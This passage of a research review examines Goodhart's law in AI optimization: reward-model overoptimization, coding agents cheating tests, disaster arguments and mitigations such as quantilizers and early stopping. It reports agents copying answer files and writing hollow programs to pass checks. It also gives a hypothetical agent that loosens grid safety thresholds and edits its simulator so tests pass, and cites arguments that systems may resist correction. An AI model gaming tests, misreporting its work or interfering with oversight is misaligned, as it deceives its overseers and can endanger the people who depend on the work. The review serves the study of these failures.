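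In their mathematical model, the values of G for the possible answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. Two separate limits apply. A policy that stays within K of one that chooses blindly can gain at most σ√(2K). The second limit comes from the data. C comparisons involve at most 2C answers and give no information about any others, so nobody can do better than to pick the best of those 2C. The expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log 2C). (Only some of the compared answers will suit a given prompt, which makes the second limit a little tighter.)

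Once K reaches about log C, a larger budget brings no further improvement and only risks overoptimization. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats. In best-of-n, the KL divergence is roughly log n - 1, so n can grow roughly in proportion to C. However, Aouad and colleagues can only guarantee a gain based on √C, and on that more cautious figure n should grow with √C.

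They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, √(log C) accounts for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for log C, 80.3% for √C and 57.1% for C. √(log C) has a small but statistically significant advantage over log C for the two larger proxies with clean labels, but log C fits slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. So the experiments clearly support some kind of logarithmic growth, but the argument for the square root depends more on the theory.

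The fits are to the height of the peak, so they support the budget rule only indirectly. The theory also predicts a ceiling rather than a fall. If the proxy were the best possible estimate of G from the comparisons, the gain would level off at the ceiling. Real reward models do worse than that, and the formula doesn't explain why.

### Correct answers and human judgments as the goal

In all these experiments, one AI model's evaluations stand in for the goal. Mathematics and programming problems offer a better standard because their answers can be checked. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model from a public collection and found that best-of-n seldom lowered the share of correct answers, and did so only in code generation. In their own mathematics experiment, four reward models scored 256 answers to each problem in two problem sets, and none of the eight combinations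 showed a statistically supported decline.

A clear decline appeared only when one reward model received the answers without the questions. The share of correct answers then peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower by n = 256. The decline disappeared when a masked question replaced the real one, so the unfamiliar format probably caused it, rather than the missing information.

These results are reassuring about moderate selection, but they fall well short of the 10 nats in the 2022 experiment. The public collection has only 32 answers per prompt, which is 2.5 nats, and 256 answers is about 4.5 nats. A failure confined to the top one in 10,000 answers would not show up in these results.

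Reinforcement learning has produced larger failures. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a language model trained on medical questions earned reward for meeting a list of written criteria. Its gold score, from a separate medical benchmark, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score on the written criteria climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

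*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an even worse result, though it is probably not extremal Goodhart. A legal reasoning model lost 43 percentage points of accuracy in training while its answers gained citations, legal jargon and length. Accuracy had already dropped from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, when the measured KL divergence was still below 0.01. An extremal failure needs a proxy that works in ordinary cases, and this one apparently never did, since its correlation with the true reward stayed near zero during training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) likewise warns against expecting G to rise and then fall with every imperfect proxy, since it can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

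Human judgments play a small part in the recent work. Rafailov and colleagues mention an earlier user study of overoptimization, but newer experiments mostly use people to check an automatic judge. For *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of answers, agreeing with each other on 78% of the pairs and with the AI judge on about 75%. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), human annotators agreed with automatic labels of reward hacking in at least 95% of cases. These checks make the automatic judges more credible on typical answers, but they are less useful for the most heavily optimized answers, where a judge that people agree with on average could fail in the same way as the proxy.

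### Coding agents that cheat on tests

Current coding agents have, in many cases, scored highly without doing the intended work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that found files containing the expected answers and copied them. Those runs scored 100%, while runs without cheating scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

The 2,243 hollow implementations that *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* classifies as extremal come from *Terminal Wrench*, by Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026). They gave three leading models programming and system administration tasks, and also told them to look for ways to pass the automatic check without solving the task as intended. The final collection contains 3,632 successful cheats on 331 tasks, and hollow implementations are the most common kind.

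These cases show that the tests were poor proxies, but they don't show extremal Goodhart. First, nobody increased the optimization pressure and watched the goal rise and then fall. The agents cheated because they were instructed to look for a way to cheat. Second, the proxy value was not extreme. A solution to this kind of task earns the reward by passing the check, and the collection also includes 2,352 honest solutions that earned it. A program that passes without working gets the same proxy value as one that works, so the high score doesn't distinguish the bad cases from the good ones.

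Agents told to cheat differed widely in how often they did. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task legitimately in 1,027 runs and cheated in 1,119, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved it legitimately in 38 and cheated in 1,495. Differences like these fit adversarial Goodhart better than extremal Goodhart, since an agent that looks for a flaw in the test is working against it. Copying a stored answer is closer to causal Goodhart, because it raises the score without solving the task.

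Some test-gaming could still be extremal. Among the programs people ordinarily write, passing a test is good evidence that a program works, because few people write programs that do nothing except pass. The label would fit much better if an agent with no instruction to cheat wrote better programs under light training, but under heavier training wrote programs that only pass the test, because the search had reached programs unlike any the test's designers had in mind.

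## Must a powerful optimizer fail, and does holding it back help?

The experiments so far produced worse answers, not disasters. Some researchers nevertheless argue that a powerful enough AI system with a fixed proxy will end in disaster. Their argument has roughly six steps:

1. Any objective that people can write down or train into a system is only a proxy.
2. People can check M against G only in ordinary cases.
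3. A stronger optimizer reaches less ordinary cases.
4. In some of those cases M is very high and G is low, so the optimizer chooses them.
5. The loss of G is disastrous, not just disappointing.
6. Nobody corrects the system in time.

Extremal Goodhart supports the claims about ordinary and unusual cases. It only partly supports the claim that G will be low in the unusual ones, because Garrabrant says only that they *may* be different. Three claims need separate premises: that every objective is a proxy, that the loss is disastrous, and that nobody corrects it.

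Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, defend the whole chain. They think every objective is a proxy because human wishes are too vague and context-dependent to turn into a formula, and that training never produces a system that fully satisfies even the formula its developers chose. To explain why nobody corrects the system, they rely on a premise unrelated to the statistics of proxies. They assume instrumental convergence, the idea that capable agents tend to stay in operation, gain resources and resist correction because doing so helps with almost any goal.

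Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step in such an argument needs its own evidence. Research on badly specified objectives can show that particular kinds of failure occur, but not how likely extinction is. Formalizing the argument is useful mainly because it requires stating the extra premises.

### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a proxy that omits part of the goal. The goal G rises with each of several attributes of the world that people value, but the proxy M depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so past a certain point the optimizer can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

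Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. G is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose M counts only revenue and engagement, which start at 1 each, while diversity and well-being start at 7 each. G starts at 16. As the optimizer shifts resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement, G rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then falls to about 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero.

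That loss is modest, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be as large as we like under two conditions. First, changing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level u, the set of feasible states with G of at least u must be compact, which here means closed and bounded.) Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Optimizing any fixed proxy that omits an attribute then eventually drives G down to the chosen level, whatever the algorithm.

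A smaller example shows what each condition does. Suppose there are two attributes, x and y, with x + y at most 0. Let G = -e^(-x) - e^(-y), so each attribute matters more as it decreases, and let M = x.

| x (the proxy) | y (omitted) | G |
|---|---|---|
| -2 | 2 | -7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | -2 |
| 2 | -2 | -7.5 |
| 5 | -5 | -148 |
| 10 | -10 | -22,026 |

Raising x helps at first, because x is the scarcer attribute. Raising it past zero lowers G, and G can fall without limit. But if y can't fall below -2, the process stops there, and G is no worse than at the start. If G were x + y, an optimizer that wasted nothing could raise x forever without lowering G. So the amount of harm depends on how far the omitted attribute can fall and how badly people need it, not only on how strong the optimizer is.

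The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) was positive overall but questioned whether the results apply to current real-world settings. The paper's model assumes M ignores some attributes completely, whereas a reward model trained on human judgments probably contains at least a little information about most things people care about.

### A fixed objective and a very capable agent

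Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* how much information about G a proxy needs to be safe. They consider what they call consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes rather than actions. In their model, the designer fixes M before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns the environment fully and chooses the policy with the highest expected M.

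They define a catastrophe as an average G below a chosen safety threshold, which lies between two baselines called the primordial value and the contemporary value. The contemporary value is the best average G that a policy can achieve when it is chosen without any information about the environment or G. It represents how things stand before anyone deploys the AI. The primordial value is the best average G that results when an agent with full knowledge of its environment optimizes an objective containing no information about G. On a scale where G runs from -1 to 1, they have in mind cases where the primordial value is near zero and the contemporary value is well above it.

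Random behaviour can be safer than skilled optimization because reaching an extreme outcome, good or bad, takes skill. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot. With random, untrained controls, it falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. That random behaviour does better than maximizing an arbitrary function is an assumption of the model, not something the theorem proves.

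The main theorem gives a minimum for the information about G that M must contain if the agent is to stay above the safety threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the reachability of the most reachable outcome, meaning the chance that a capable agent could bring that outcome about, averaged over the possible environments. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability equal to the safety threshold and another that does so with probability equal to the primordial value plus half its standard deviation.

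To see why 1/p appears, suppose p is one in a million and all outcomes are sorted into a million groups. The agent will be able to reach only one group, and nobody knows which one when the designer fixes M. The agent will choose the outcome in that group that M scores highest. To be safe, M has to rank a safe outcome first in most of the groups, and each group requires separate information.

The bound is sometimes small. With a threshold of 0.5 and a probability of 0.001 for the second coin, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, M needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is not much by current standards. Marklund and colleagues get a far larger figure for a coding agent. Specifying one complete record of its future observations might take terabytes, and safety might require millions or billions of such records. Safe outcomes would have to be unimaginably rare among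 all possible outcomes for D itself to reach a terabyte.

That could be true of long records, almost all of which are noise, but a short rule might exclude the noise. The theorem doesn't allow such rules, because it assumes that the values of G for different outcomes are independent and identically distributed. Learning that one blackout is bad therefore gives no information about any other blackout. The theorem also assumes that the values of outcomes are independent of which outcomes the agent can reach.

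Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption is a limitation and prove a second version in which similar outcomes form groups with the same G. They argue that p, now the chance of reaching a group, may stay as small because similar outcomes may be reachable or unreachable together. The conclusion depends heavily on this link between similar outcomes. If each outcome independently had a one-in-a-million chance of being reachable, a group of 10 million would almost always contain a reachable one, and the factor 1/p would drop from a million to about 1.

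Their practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy rewards fewer outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. Outages fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An agent acting at random would probably never get a code change accepted. Loosening the thresholds fits extremal Goodhart, since fewer outages are a good sign when people run the grid in the usual way. Changing the simulator is closer to causal Goodhart.

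### Objections and replies

Not every proxy fails. Maier and colleagues concede that the theorems about heavy tails cover only particular families of distributions, and that harder selection keeps helping in the benign class. But they argue that nobody can tell in advance which class a real system belongs to, and that a thin-tailed error is unlikely because errors can grow in so many directions. They therefore call strong Goodhart, where further optimization does harm, a "plausible default". Not knowing how heavy the tail is justifies caution, but it isn't evidence that the tail is heavy. Their conclusion also goes further than the theorems, because even a heavy-tailed error may only return G to its starting average.

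Another objection is that most known reward hacking is harmless and easy to fix. Marklund and colleagues agree, and add that no single bad outcome is inevitable, since a designer who finds a loophole can usually close it. However, they argue that there are too many possible loopholes to list in advance. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, also concede that large models rarely fail completely at the task. But they cite evidence that training on harmless-looking shortcuts can generalize into deception and gaming of oversight. If that happens, closing one loophole would not remove the model's general tendency to look for others.

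A small error in the proxy can also cause a large loss. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a valuable final goal, but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before trying again. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and each round takes 1,000 steps, so pursuing it earns an average of 0.1 per step. If the proxy also gives 5 per step for waiting at an intermediate stage, the best policy under the proxy is to wait there forever. This supports the claim that losses can be severe, but it isn't extremal Goodhart, because the intermediate stage isn't unusual.

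Objectives can also be revised, and critics of fixed proxies largely agree with the objection on this point. Marklund and colleagues say their theory covers only objectives fixed at the start, and they recommend continuing to learn what people want while the system operates. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that revision can work if the optimizer lowers an omitted attribute only when doing so raises the proxy. The designer builds the proxy from the attributes where extra resources currently increase G the most, lets the optimizer run briefly, and then chooses again. In the two-attribute example, that means raising x until both attributes are at zero and then stopping.

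Their guarantee requires the system to change the world slowly compared with how often people update the proxy, and not to interfere with the updates. Instrumental convergence could give the system a reason to interfere. Timing also matters because models that had already overoptimized in Wolf and colleagues' experiment did not recover.

Finally, real systems don't maximize fully. Developers usually stop training early and then run the model with fixed weights, so it isn't explicitly optimizing an objective while in use. Marklund and colleagues concede this and leave open whether such a model might still behave as if it were optimizing one. Maier and colleagues treat incomplete training as a further danger, because the model may end up pursuing something other than M. But incomplete training also means less optimization pressure, and they don't show which effect is larger.

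### Choosing from the top of a trusted distribution

If strong optimization causes the failure, weaker optimization might prevent it. Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information about G the designer can supply, some proxy and some positive amount of optimization pressure together do better than the contemporary value. The starting policies must sometimes differ in how good they are, or there would be nothing to choose between. But the theorem doesn't give the right amount of pressure, and the guaranteed improvement may be tiny. Maier and colleagues want a "principled limit" on optimization, but they also argue that nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand, so it's unclear where they would set the limit.

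Jessica Taylor's quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks them by M. It then picks at random from, say, the top 1% instead of taking the very best. The main guarantee in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which introduces the method, is that choosing from the top 1% can raise the expected harm at most a hundredfold, and choosing from the top 10% at most tenfold.

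Restricting the choice to the top 1% makes each remaining action at most 100 times as likely as before. So for any measure of harm that is never negative, the expected harm can rise at most a hundredfold, even if nobody knows what the measure is. Suppose one in a million of a person's possible actions would be disastrous, and those actions happen to have the highest M. A full optimizer would certainly choose one, while the quantilizer would do so at most one time in 10,000. If one action in 100 were disastrous, the bound would be 100%, so it would guarantee nothing.

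A quantilizer can't find a brilliant plan that the trusted distribution would never produce. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, partly because the increases in probability can multiply. Picking from the top 1% can make a choice up to 100 times as likely. If harm requires an unusual combination of three choices, and the system picks each one separately this way, that combination can become a million times as likely.

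Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the method on three simple control tasks and games, using recordings of human play as the trusted distribution. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forward, but its proxy rewarded leaning forward, so the full optimizer leaned over and fell. Quantilizers beat the full optimizer in all three environments. They did clearly better than plain imitation of the recordings only in the hopping task, and somewhat worse in the other two. Lack of data may be part of the difficulty, since the top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is only about four games.

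Carey also showed that the guarantee requires a limit on how far G can exceed M. Without this limit, very good actions could offset very bad ones in the trusted distribution's average, and the quantilizer might keep only the bad ones. Only the pinball task met this requirement, yet the method worked best on the hopping task, so the theory did not predict the results well.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, because it makes any answer at most n times as likely, but large errors are still possible. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that in one case the shortfall from the best policy grows at least in proportion to √n times the reward model's error. An answer that turns up about three times in n draws on average can have an error √(n/3) times the typical one without noticeably changing the average accuracy, and it will appear in the sample about 95% of the time. Its error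 can be nearly 6 times the typical one for n = 100, and 58 times for n = 10,000. This is a worst case, but it shows why good average accuracy does not make a large n safe.

### Stopping early

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule from geometry. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and M and G each rise fastest in one direction. If the angle between these directions is less than 90 degrees, moving straight in M's direction also raises G. Eventually the path hits a face of the solid and has to slide along it. M still rises, but the new direction may lower G. The circle in Garrabrant's counterexample has much the same effect, because the limits on what is possible stop M and G from rising together.

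The rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between M and G. Optimization stops when M's rate of increase, per unit of change in the policy, falls below sin θ times its maximum, because beyond that point some goal within θ of M would start to fall. The threshold is 50% of the maximum rate for θ = 30 degrees and 17% for θ = 10 degrees.

In 30,400 tests on small artificial environments, G fell at some stage in only 19.3% of cases, even though the proxies were randomly generated. The stopping rule prevented every drop, but it reduced the reward by an average of 10% to 44%, depending on the environment, because it guards against the worst goal that θ allows.

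The main difficulty is finding θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgments or from the amount of training data. But the angle depends on M and G in every state, including those nobody has seen. This brings back the original extremal problem, because an estimate from ordinary cases could be much too small, and the rule may then offer no protection.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

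In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start with a quantity that is easier to measure, the correlation r between M and G under a base policy. The base policy is the behaviour people had in mind when they chose the proxy. They say that reward hacking has occurred if optimizing a correlated proxy makes G worse than it was under the base policy. To prevent this, they penalize the chi-squared divergence between the new policy and the base policy. Like KL divergence, it measures how far behaviour has moved, but it penalizes large increases in rare behaviour much more heavily.

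The same geometry gives a condition for improvement. Let χ² be the divergence, and measure the increase in M in standard deviations under the base policy. G must improve if

increase in M > √((1 - r²) × χ²)

With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, an increase of more than 0.6 standard deviations in M guarantees that G improves. With r = 0.95, an increase of 0.32 is enough, so an optimizer needs less restraint when its proxy is better.

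This helps with the heavy-tailed scores for which a KL penalty fails. The policy in the earlier example has a KL divergence of only 0.0003 but a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million, so even a weak penalty on chi-squared divergence would rule it out.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compare how often each policy visits each state, not just how it acts there, because small changes in action can lead to very different states. They tested this in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in training a language model from human feedback. Penalizing changes in the states visited led to better true reward in all of these environments, whereas the usual penalty on actions was hard to tune in some of them. Chi-squared penalties also tended to be less sensitive to the chosen strength than KL penalties.

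The method still depends on the base policy. The divergence is infinite for anything the base policy never does, so the guarantee can't cover a new treatment or strategy outside its range. Marklund and colleagues raise the same objection to limiting capability in general. They argue that it also limits how much value the system can produce, and that the main reason to want a superintelligent system is to discover things people don't know how to do.
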